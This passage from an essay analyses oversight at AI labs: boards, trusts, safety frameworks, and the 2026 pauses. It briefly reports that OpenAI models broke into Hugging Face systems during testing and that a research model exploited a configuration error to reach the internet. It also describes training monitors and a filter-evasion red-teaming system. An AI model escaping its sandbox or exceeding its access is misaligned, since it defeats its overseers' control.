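These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, said in 2024 that he had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. A part-time board learns about safety mostly from the chief executive. If it stops believing him, it loses its main way of overseeing safety, even if no particular product worries it.

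Fried says the directors put investors at risk and "achieved the exact opposite of their mission", since Altman stayed and the people most concerned about safety left. He and Reiter see a precedent in Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the Israeli licensee's agreement. Unilever responded in 2022 by giving the licensee a permanent right to sell the brand there, and it later spun off its ice cream business.

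The comparison is useful because in both cases the overseers got the formal decision they wanted but not the outcome. But it's only two cases, and OpenAI's board also handled its decision badly, giving employees and investors almost no warning and very little explanation. A board that had prepared its evidence and a credible successor might have kept more of the staff. So the events of 2023 show only that formal power can fail against people a company can't replace.

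### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, was initially a member. That September it became a committee of outside directors chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee oversees how OpenAI tests and secures its models.

Under OpenAI's own policy, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates, rather than the committee, normally decides on the release, as Stokel-Walker explains. The committee can intervene, but this is weaker than requiring its consent for every release, because it has to notice a problem and then choose to act, probably while the launch is already approaching.

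### The restructuring of October 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake. It also holds the right to appoint and remove every director, which a 26% stake alone wouldn't usually give it.

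The attorneys general of Delaware and California had a say in this. These officials supervise charities on the public's behalf, and OpenAI was a Delaware nonprofit based in California. Either could have gone to court to oppose the restructuring. In return for their not objecting, OpenAI accepted conditions, of which the most important for safety were that:

1. the foundation keeps its power to appoint and remove the company's directors;
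2. on safety and security questions, those directors consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests;
3. the safety committee stays inside the foundation, and can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds;
4. the committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's, though he can observe the company's board meetings;
5. OpenAI gives advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

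Ellen Aprill, an emeritus professor of tax law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks these terms protect the public better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But she worries because many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation's wealth also depends on the company, since its main asset is the 26% stake.

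The Delaware terms gave the foundation a year to have at least two directors who did not serve on the company's board, including the chair of the safety committee. In September 2026, the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who observes the company's board without a vote, which seems to have met the condition about a month before the deadline. Two independent directors are better than none, but they are still a small minority if, as Fried says, nearly all the others serve on both boards.

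Most safety advocates worry that the foundation's directors won't use their powers under the new arrangement, but Fried worries that some future director will, because the directors are no more constrained than the board was in 2023. He concedes that the present directors are "probably not going to do anything crazy", but he thinks a structure has to work with whoever succeeds them. He also thinks OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to change the agreement if the structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price.

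Google could end DeepMind's panel with a statement from a spokesperson, whereas OpenAI would have to persuade public officials in two states to lift its conditions, and they could refuse. But an attorney general could also agree, and voters or a later officeholder may care less about AI safety than about keeping a large employer. The conditions move the decision outside the company, where political pressure matters more and commercial pressure somewhat less.

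Outsiders can't easily tell whether the committee has ever used its power to seek a delay. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could ask for a release to be delayed, but declined to say whether it ever had, because its proceedings were confidential. Aprill's broader complaint about OpenAI's governance is that the law doesn't require the company to publish much. If the committee held back a model in 2026, nobody had to announce it, so the lack of a publicly known veto is poor evidence of whether it did.

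### How Anthropic's trust works

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It too is a public benefit corporation, and in 2023 it announced a Long-Term Benefit Trust to hold it to its purpose. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as an independent body of five "financially disinterested" members. Control runs from the trustees to the company in four steps.

1. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect new trustees themselves.
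2. The trust holds a single Class T share, which pays nothing and has no expiry date.
3. That share lets the trust elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. The number grew in stages, so the trust did not have the right to a majority at first.
4. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive.

Four trustees were in office in October 2026, and one seat was empty. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist.

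The trustees can't directly order Anthropic to do much. If they believe the company is about to release a dangerous model, they can advise its leaders against it. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) describes giving such advice as part of their role. If the leaders disagree, the trustees can take their concern to the directors they elected. If those directors won't act, the trustees can replace them, and the new majority can tell the chief executive to stop the release or find another chief executive. This could take weeks, and the model might be released before then.

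The trustees have a more direct veto over one kind of decision. Anthropic's safety policy normally lets the chief executive and one other executive make the final judgement on a model's risks. But according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), both the board and the trust must approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI creates much of the same danger anyway. The veto is well placed, because this is the argument a company under competitive pressure is most likely to make. However, the rule is in a policy that Anthropic writes, not in its charter.

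The trust also receives advance notice of some major events. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), these include the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the company's shares. DeepMind's reviewers had no right to such notice.

### Who can overrule the trustees

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. The new share structure gave the founders much more say relative to other shareholders and complicated the trust's majority.

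Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold a Class F share with 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors the trust doesn't choose. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the founders also own about 240 million ordinary shares each, or roughly a tenth of the company in total. Public shareholders can never hold more than 49.9% of the vote. Amazon and Google hold mainly non-voting shares, so Google has almost no formal control at Anthropic, unlike at DeepMind.

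The trust also has less control over one of its four seats than over the other three. *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's summary of a TechCrunch report, explains that when the trust fills this "designated" seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the question to an employee vote. Stock exchange rules would normally require that committee to be independent of management, but Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because of the trust's power over the board. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, describes this part of the filing.

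In a serious dispute, then, the trust can count on choosing only three of the seven directors. The fourth, which gives it a majority, may depend on the staff. OpenAI's employees decided the outcome in 2023 by threatening to resign, and Anthropic has now given its employees a formal vote on a narrower question. They might well side with the trust, since many people join Anthropic because they worry about AI, but the result could also affect the value of their shares.

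A supermajority of stockholders could also change or end the trust itself. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by lawyers who worked on the trust's design, calls the trust "a kind of modest experiment" and describes this power as a safeguard. The required supermajority would grow over time.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, doubted that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked, because investors can remove them. Fried thinks the trust might work for the same reason. He expects trustees who know they can be removed to push the company "in a certain direction" without going too far, and so to avoid a disaster like OpenAI's. Both are probably right about how trustees would behave, but they disagree about whether the company should be able to outvote the trustees when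 the two sides can't compromise.

Fried was speaking in June, before Anthropic published its new share structure. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the check on the trustees now comes less from Wall Street than from the people they are supposed to watch, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

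The founders' control is temporary. Their special share disappears after 90 days in which fewer than three of the seven remain in the company that holds it, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust will run Anthropic from then on. So the trust is a weak check on the founders but a much stronger one on their successors. This is an advantage over DeepMind's arrangements, but it offers little reassurance to anyone who expects the most dangerous decisions to come in the next few years, while the founders are still in charge.

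### The unpublished terms

For three years Anthropic described the trust in outline but did not publish the agreement that governs it, so outsiders couldn't tell how large a majority could end it or who could take it to court. In early October 2026 the blogger loops read Anthropic's charter and found no way to abolish the trust's share without the trust's consent, which meant the mechanism had to be in the unpublished agreement. Later that month the Wall Street Journal complained that a trust with enormous influence operated under undisclosed terms, in an article that the Swiss magazine Bilanz published in translation as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026).

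Four days after that translation appeared, Anthropic filed the agreement with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it needed to sell shares to the public. This largely answers the complaint about secrecy, though Anthropic disclosed the agreement for a stock market listing after three years of requests had failed.

The published terms make it hard for outsiders to enforce the agreement. To do so, a shareholder or group must have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year, and must keep them until the lawsuit ends. Reuters reported an expected value of about $1.5 trillion for the whole company, so few investors could afford such a stake. The trustees, the company and the founders' holding company can also enforce the agreement, as Sharma notes, but members of the public cannot. At OpenAI, by contrast, two attorneys general have a formal role on the public's behalf.

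### What the trust has done

The trust's visible work so far has been electing directors. By October 2026 these included Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan and Liddell form the board's safety and risk committee. The trustees also wrote a closing commentary for Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), in which the company assesses its own progress.

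The trustees have been slower to use the power they already have. Jay Kreps, whom the trust had elected, resigned from the board in May 2026, and the trust, which was responsible for filling his seat, had still not done so in late October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others, with the chief executive breaking ties under the charter then in force. The trust therefore went at least five months without the board majority it was entitled to.

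The trust also lost a member to the company. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, had become a trustee. In August he left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Nobody has suggested that he went easy on the company as a trustee, and companies naturally want to hire people they have come to respect. But a trustee who may want a job at the company is not completely disinterested, even if he owns no shares. A waiting period between the two roles would be an easy remedy.

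Mowshowitz objects that the trust still looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its membership supports his objection. Anthropic's filing lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise the trustees should have, but none of the four in office made their career in it. One of the original five, Paul Christiano, did, and he now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. The trustees can ask experts for advice, but like DeepMind's reviewers, they need to know what to ask.

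### Sturdier than a review panel?

| | OpenAI's board in 2023 | OpenAI's safety committee | Anthropic's trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who appoints it? | Its existing directors | The foundation's board | The existing trustees |
| What can it see? | Mostly what managers told it | Safety and security work; the chair observes company board meetings | What managers share, plus notice of some major events |
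| What can it stop? | Could dismiss the chief executive | The release of a model | Some releases directly; otherwise it must act through directors |
| Who can abolish it? | No outsider on paper; staff and investors forced most directors out | The foundation, but the attorneys general could object | Founders and employees together, according to Mowshowitz |
| Has it stopped anything? | Removed Altman for four days | Not publicly known | Fried called it untested in June 2026 |

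These bodies have one clear advantage over DeepMind's panel in that they are unlikely to disappear by accident. The panel lapsed in a reorganisation, but ending one of the bodies at OpenAI or Anthropic would require a deliberate legal step, and other people would have the chance to object.

They may also have effects the public never sees. A chief executive who knows that the safety committee can halt a launch has a reason to fix the problem first. If that happens often, the committee will rarely need to veto a launch, and its record will look empty because it is effective. DeepMind's panel could threaten only embarrassment, which is easier for a company to tolerate than a cancelled launch.

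An oversight body whose members always gave way would also have an empty record, and outsiders can't currently tell the two cases apart. The only open confrontation between one of these bodies and a chief executive was at OpenAI in 2023, and the chief executive won. OpenAI has since improved the legal terms, but it could still lose its staff to a rival within a week.

Saying no to a launch has also become riskier. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against about $131 billion in hand. A company in that position needs its revenue to keep growing quickly, so a director who delays an important model risks more than one bad quarter. Sharma proposes that, before approving a launch, boards ask their finance chief to work out the effects of a 90-day delay, including which bills would continue and what the company would owe its customers. This is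 sensible because a director is much more likely to order a pause if she already knows the company can survive it.

Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, calls Anthropic's choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He is right, and the same applies to OpenAI's committee. But the directors who fired Altman had the nerve to act and still lost, because the staff would not follow them. Trustees and directors at either company can do little about that unless they have won employees' confidence before the dispute begins.

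## Frontier labs' safety commitments under competition

The boards and trusts at frontier labs mostly oversee promises the companies wrote themselves. A board can hold a company to its safety framework only while the framework still requires something. By late 2026 some of these promises were more than three years old, and the labs had spent those years competing for customers, researchers and computing power.

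### Promises made to governments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, gave the US government eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined a year later. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the list. The companies would:

1. have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses;
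2. share information about risks with governments and each other;
3. protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. help people to recognise AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish a report on each significant new model, including the results of safety tests;
7. research the risks of AI to society;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

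The commitments applied only to models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations covered the same issues. AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) noted that some of them called for outside oversight without specifying who would do it or hold the companies accountable.

Sixteen organisations made a more demanding promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in early 2025, that defined the level of risk it considered intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below the thresholds it had set, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

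The text, reproduced in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also has a clause that attracted much less attention. It lets signatories' approaches "evolve in the future" if they publish their reasons, and it applies to all eight numbered paragraphs, including the one with the promise not to deploy. So a company that published its reasons could arguably weaken even that promise without breaking the agreement.

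There was already some reason to doubt promises made at summits. At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, four leading developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that by late April 2024 three of the four had not given the UK's testing institute the agreed access.

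### Scoring sixteen companies

Companies sometimes report on their own progress, as OpenAI did before the 2025 summit in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025). *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is an outside assessment. It divides the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company got a point for each question if it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 answers. They agreed on about three quarters, and the whole team discussed the rest.

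The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13%. All 16 companies had published what their models could do, which also helps them promote their products.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of them scored zero. The paper's abstract gives the average as 17% and its results section as 22.9%. The lower figure must be right, because no company scored above two thirds, and with 11 zeros the average can't be higher than 21%. The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34%. This is odd, since a company that wants people to claim a reward has every reason to advertise it.

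These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ a lot from what they did. Companies had promised to publish evidence only under the sixth commitment, and a company with excellent security might prefer not to describe it. The method could also be too generous. Wang and colleagues ignored leaks and press reports, and gave credit for a constructive step even if the company did something else that contradicted it. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. The study also can't show whether a company did anything it wouldn't have done without the commitments.

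OpenAI's 83% score doesn't mean it kept 83% of its promises. One of the five points it missed was for empowering its trust and safety teams, a point that only Google and Inflection earned. A separate promise OpenAI made the same month as the White House commitments shows what can happen when a safety team depends on its employer for resources.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work out how people could control superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than humans. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company, and the researcher Jan Leike would lead it. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years.

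The words "to date" made this promise smaller than it sounded. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, it was promising the team 20 units, or five a year over four years. If OpenAI was using 1,000 units a year by 2025, the team's share would be half a percent.

Even so, the team apparently never got the promised computing power. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more. His sources were anonymous, but Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He and Sutskever left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it.

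On the available evidence, OpenAI broke this promise, or at best let it lapse when the team that was supposed to benefit from it was disbanded. OpenAI could argue that the four years don't end until July 2027 and that safety research by its other teams should count. But it has not published figures that would settle the matter, and nobody outside the company could check them if it did.

Commercial pressure is a likely cause, because the company can't use the safety team's computing time to train a product or serve customers. Unlike most safety promises, which require little until a danger appears, this one required the company to give up computing time every day.

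### Gemini 2.5 Pro's late report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. About three weeks later it published a six-page model card describing the model and its tests, but critics found the card lacking in detail. A fuller report followed at the end of April.

That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments (Time, *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*, 2025). The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter, and the signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a campaigner for children's rights online. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models went through rigorous safety checks. In the spring it had called the March version "experimental" and said that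 documentation would come when the model was more generally available.

Google's defence has some basis in the text of the commitments. Neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments set a deadline for publishing a report. The Seoul commitments required companies to assess risks before deploying a model, and there is no public evidence that Google skipped those assessments.

But the White House commitment covered "all new significant model public releases" above a certain level of capability, with no exception for experiments. Most people would say a company has released a model if the public can use it. Google was also relying on a label it had chosen itself. If a company can postpone its report by calling a release experimental, the promise has little effect in the weeks when outsiders most need the information.

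Google arguably met the commitment late. This is less serious than never reporting, because researchers eventually got a document they could criticise. But a late safety report is worth less than a charity's late annual report, since its main use is to let people object before millions of others use the product. Google was competing closely with OpenAI at the time, so commercial pressure probably explains the hurried release, although no public document proves it.

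### OpenAI's clause about rivals

The first version of OpenAI's safety framework, published in December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower with safeguards in place. The April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* dropped this risk rating and allows the release of a model with "High" capabilities once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks. Models with "Critical" capabilities also require such safeguards during development.

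The 2025 version also added a clause saying OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

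The reasoning is that a safeguard does less good when people can easily avoid it. If a rival's model will already explain how to make a nerve agent, a filter on OpenAI's model mostly sends the user to the rival. OpenAI would lose customers and prevent little harm.

A second unsafe model can still add to the danger. It may be better at the task, cheaper, or available to people whom the first company has blocked. The clause also lets the least careful company influence everyone else's standards, because a lab that must be only slightly safer than its worst competitor can greatly lower its safeguards without breaking its commitment.

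Anthropic had a similar provision before OpenAI did. In a footnote to the October 2024 version of its framework, it said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. In that case, it would acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate. Both companies' commitments therefore allowed them to weaken safeguards in response to competitors.

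OpenAI rewrote its commitment fairly honestly, since it announced the clause openly and would have to make another public announcement to use it. When OpenAI faced its first possible Critical model in August 2026, it slowed down and strengthened its safeguards.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023. It was modeled on biosafety levels, which require laboratories to take stricter precautions with more dangerous germs. More capable models would fall under higher AI Safety Levels, each with its own required safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*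 quotes the original wording, which said Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

Anthropic made a smaller change in May 2025, about a week before it released its first model under the third safety level. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, pointed out that the security standard for that level no longer required protection against theft of model weights by employees who already had access to systems that process them. Anthropic may have been right that this protection was difficult to provide, but the timing suggests that it adjusted the requirement to fit what it was ready to do.

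On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains recommendations for the whole industry, a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of the company's own goals, and regular "Risk Reports", with rules for outside review. An appendix covers commitments that depend on what competitors do. Time reported that Anthropic would now delay development only if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

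Anthropic told Business Insider that its decision to ease its safety restrictions reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an interview in which an executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) also argued in its announcement that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that a company might be unable to meet the highest security requirements alone.

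The argument about competitors has merit, even if it also serves as an excuse for making money. If the most careful lab stops while others continue, those others will build the most powerful models and have more influence over how people use them. But this was equally true in 2023, when Anthropic already had larger rivals and made the promise anyway. It had hoped that other companies and governments would follow, and by 2026 it had concluded that not enough of them had.

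Anthropic rewrote this promise openly. It dated and numbered the new policy, and it keeps the old versions online, with marked-up copies showing the changes in recent ones. There is no public evidence that the condition for a pause had arisen and that Anthropic ignored it. Anthropic behaved much better than OpenAI did over the computing pledge. But people who relied on the promise, including employees who joined because of it, lost the same protection as if Anthropic had broken it.

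### Must a safety framework change?

Labs often defend their revisions by saying that the science is young. This defence is worth taking seriously, because in 2023 the labs were writing rules for models that nobody had built. They were bound to get some tests wrong, and a company that refused to correct them would be following a bad rule to protect its reputation. Frequent revision can also suggest that somebody is using the document. Anthropic revised its new policy four times between February and July 2026.

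The defence works better for a framework's tests than for its commitments about what the company will do once it finds a danger. New knowledge about testing is a good reason to change the tests. If a biology exam no longer separates dangerous models from harmless ones, the lab should write a better exam, but that is no reason to drop its promise to pause if a model fails.

In February 2026, Anthropic changed both parts. Its point about ambiguous tests fits the defence well, since a strict trigger is hard to apply when nobody can tell whether a model has met it. Its point about rivals "blazing ahead" does not fit, because it concerns the competitive disadvantage of keeping the promise, and the models had not become less dangerous.

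Anthropic's better reply is that a company should not leave a promise on its website that it no longer expects to keep. Withdrawing the promise openly shows governments and the public that they can't depend on the company to stop, and gives them time to pass laws. This is a good argument for announcing the change, but in making it Anthropic concedes that it could not keep its original promise under competition.

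A revised framework can also create new promises, and Anthropic has kept at least one. In February it set a goal of building an automated system that could match the combined participants in its public reward scheme at finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was specific and had a deadline, but Anthropic judged its own success, and meeting the goal required far less sacrifice than halting a training run would.

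### The pauses of 2026

In February, Anthropic argued that it made little sense for one company to stop alone. By the end of November, Anthropic and OpenAI had each halted some of their work, though no law or agreement required the other to do the same.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI then found early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for hacking, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, and it slowed Astra's development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier lab had previously slowed a model's development because of cyber risks.

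OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest training run on hold. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that a new monitoring system would add about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and that OpenAI would not pass this on to customers.

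Under the new rule described in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the monitoring system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff must pause the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

OpenAI soon had to stop again, in September, after its monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It had also held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, that needed more time to meet its safety standards.

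OpenAI's slowdown is the best evidence that a written safety framework can restrain a lab. In 2025, OpenAI promised to have strong safeguards during the development of a Critical model, and it slowed down when it thought it might have such a model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed in September that the model had reached that level. OpenAI was not acting only on principle, since it had just suffered an embarrassing breach and was in touch with the White House about the delay. But even under that scrutiny, it could have apologised and carried on training.

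OpenAI's next promises included both rules and aspirations. On 28 September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that labs should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A full safety case, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, is an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star", so it had not promised to produce one every time. By November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI was describing a firmer rule, under which a model and its safeguards must pass a review before moving from research to staff use, and again before public release.

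Anthropic initially saw no need to follow, arguing in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A month later its chief executive had changed his mind about the general speed of progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that commercial incentives could worsen the risks and that companies must slow the improvement of their models.

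On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to allow time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. According to a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

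Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay to training would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

The two views are compatible. Six weeks can be a long time for a company to delay its next model, but Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its competitors' work continued. The delay is useful because it gives Anthropic more time to secure one model, but it gives the rest of the world almost no extra time to prepare.

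It is also unclear how much the delay hurt Anthropic. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news. Investors may have expected it to lose little, or may have liked the prospect of a safer product. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had observed in September that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. A leader can wait more easily than a company in third place, and it gains if its rivals agree to wait too.

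Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the company sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when that sets it back in the near term. That seems fair, given that Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause and then paused anyway within the same year.

The pause does not undo the February change, however. Amodei presented the pause as a recent decision to hold the company to a higher standard, and he could delay further "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). So Anthropic will decide for itself whether it has done enough. Its present leaders' willingness to wait in November 2026 is weak evidence of what they would do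 if Anthropic were behind its competitors, or what their successors would do.

Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have also begun to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. If the evaluators get the access they need, outsiders will have better evidence for judging the next pause than an essay by the chief executive.

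### Warnings from inside

Employees can see much of what a lab keeps from the public, and many of them were worried in 2026. In September, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. *AISN #81* (2026), a Center for AI Safety newsletter, reported his resignation and warnings, and a more mixed view from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but considered current models low-risk.

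David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. In late November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

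These warnings don't prove that either company broke a promise. People who resign are not a random sample of the staff, and most can't publish the evidence behind their views. But Robinson's departure is more telling than most, because he was responsible for the documents that outsiders use to check whether OpenAI keeps its promises.

Staff can also push a company to keep safety commitments that competition pushes it to drop. Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. If he is right, a lab that abandons its promises may have trouble hiring, which gives voluntary commitments some force even when no court or regulator will enforce them.

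The people who care most about safety may be the first to leave frontier labs. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged them to do so in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). Their departure might embarrass a lab into changing course, and they would no longer be lending it their reputations. But colleagues who worry less about safety would then make the next decision about a pause.

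## Legal means of making a lab's promises binding

Employees who resign in protest can embarrass a lab but can't force it to keep a promise. Embarrassment may be enough if the lab meant the promise. The American chemical industry has relied on this kind of pressure since 1989, and researchers have measured the results.

### What the chemical industry's promises achieved

In the 1980s a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most of the public did not distinguish one company from another. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to join. It had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices.

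Like today's safety frameworks, Responsible Care left each company to set its own targets. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Companies graded their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member but had never done so for breaking the codes.

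King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme reduced pollution anyway. They used the toxic emissions reports that factories must file by law, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each year, they estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit and compared this with its actual emissions, to see whether members' plants improved faster than other companies'.

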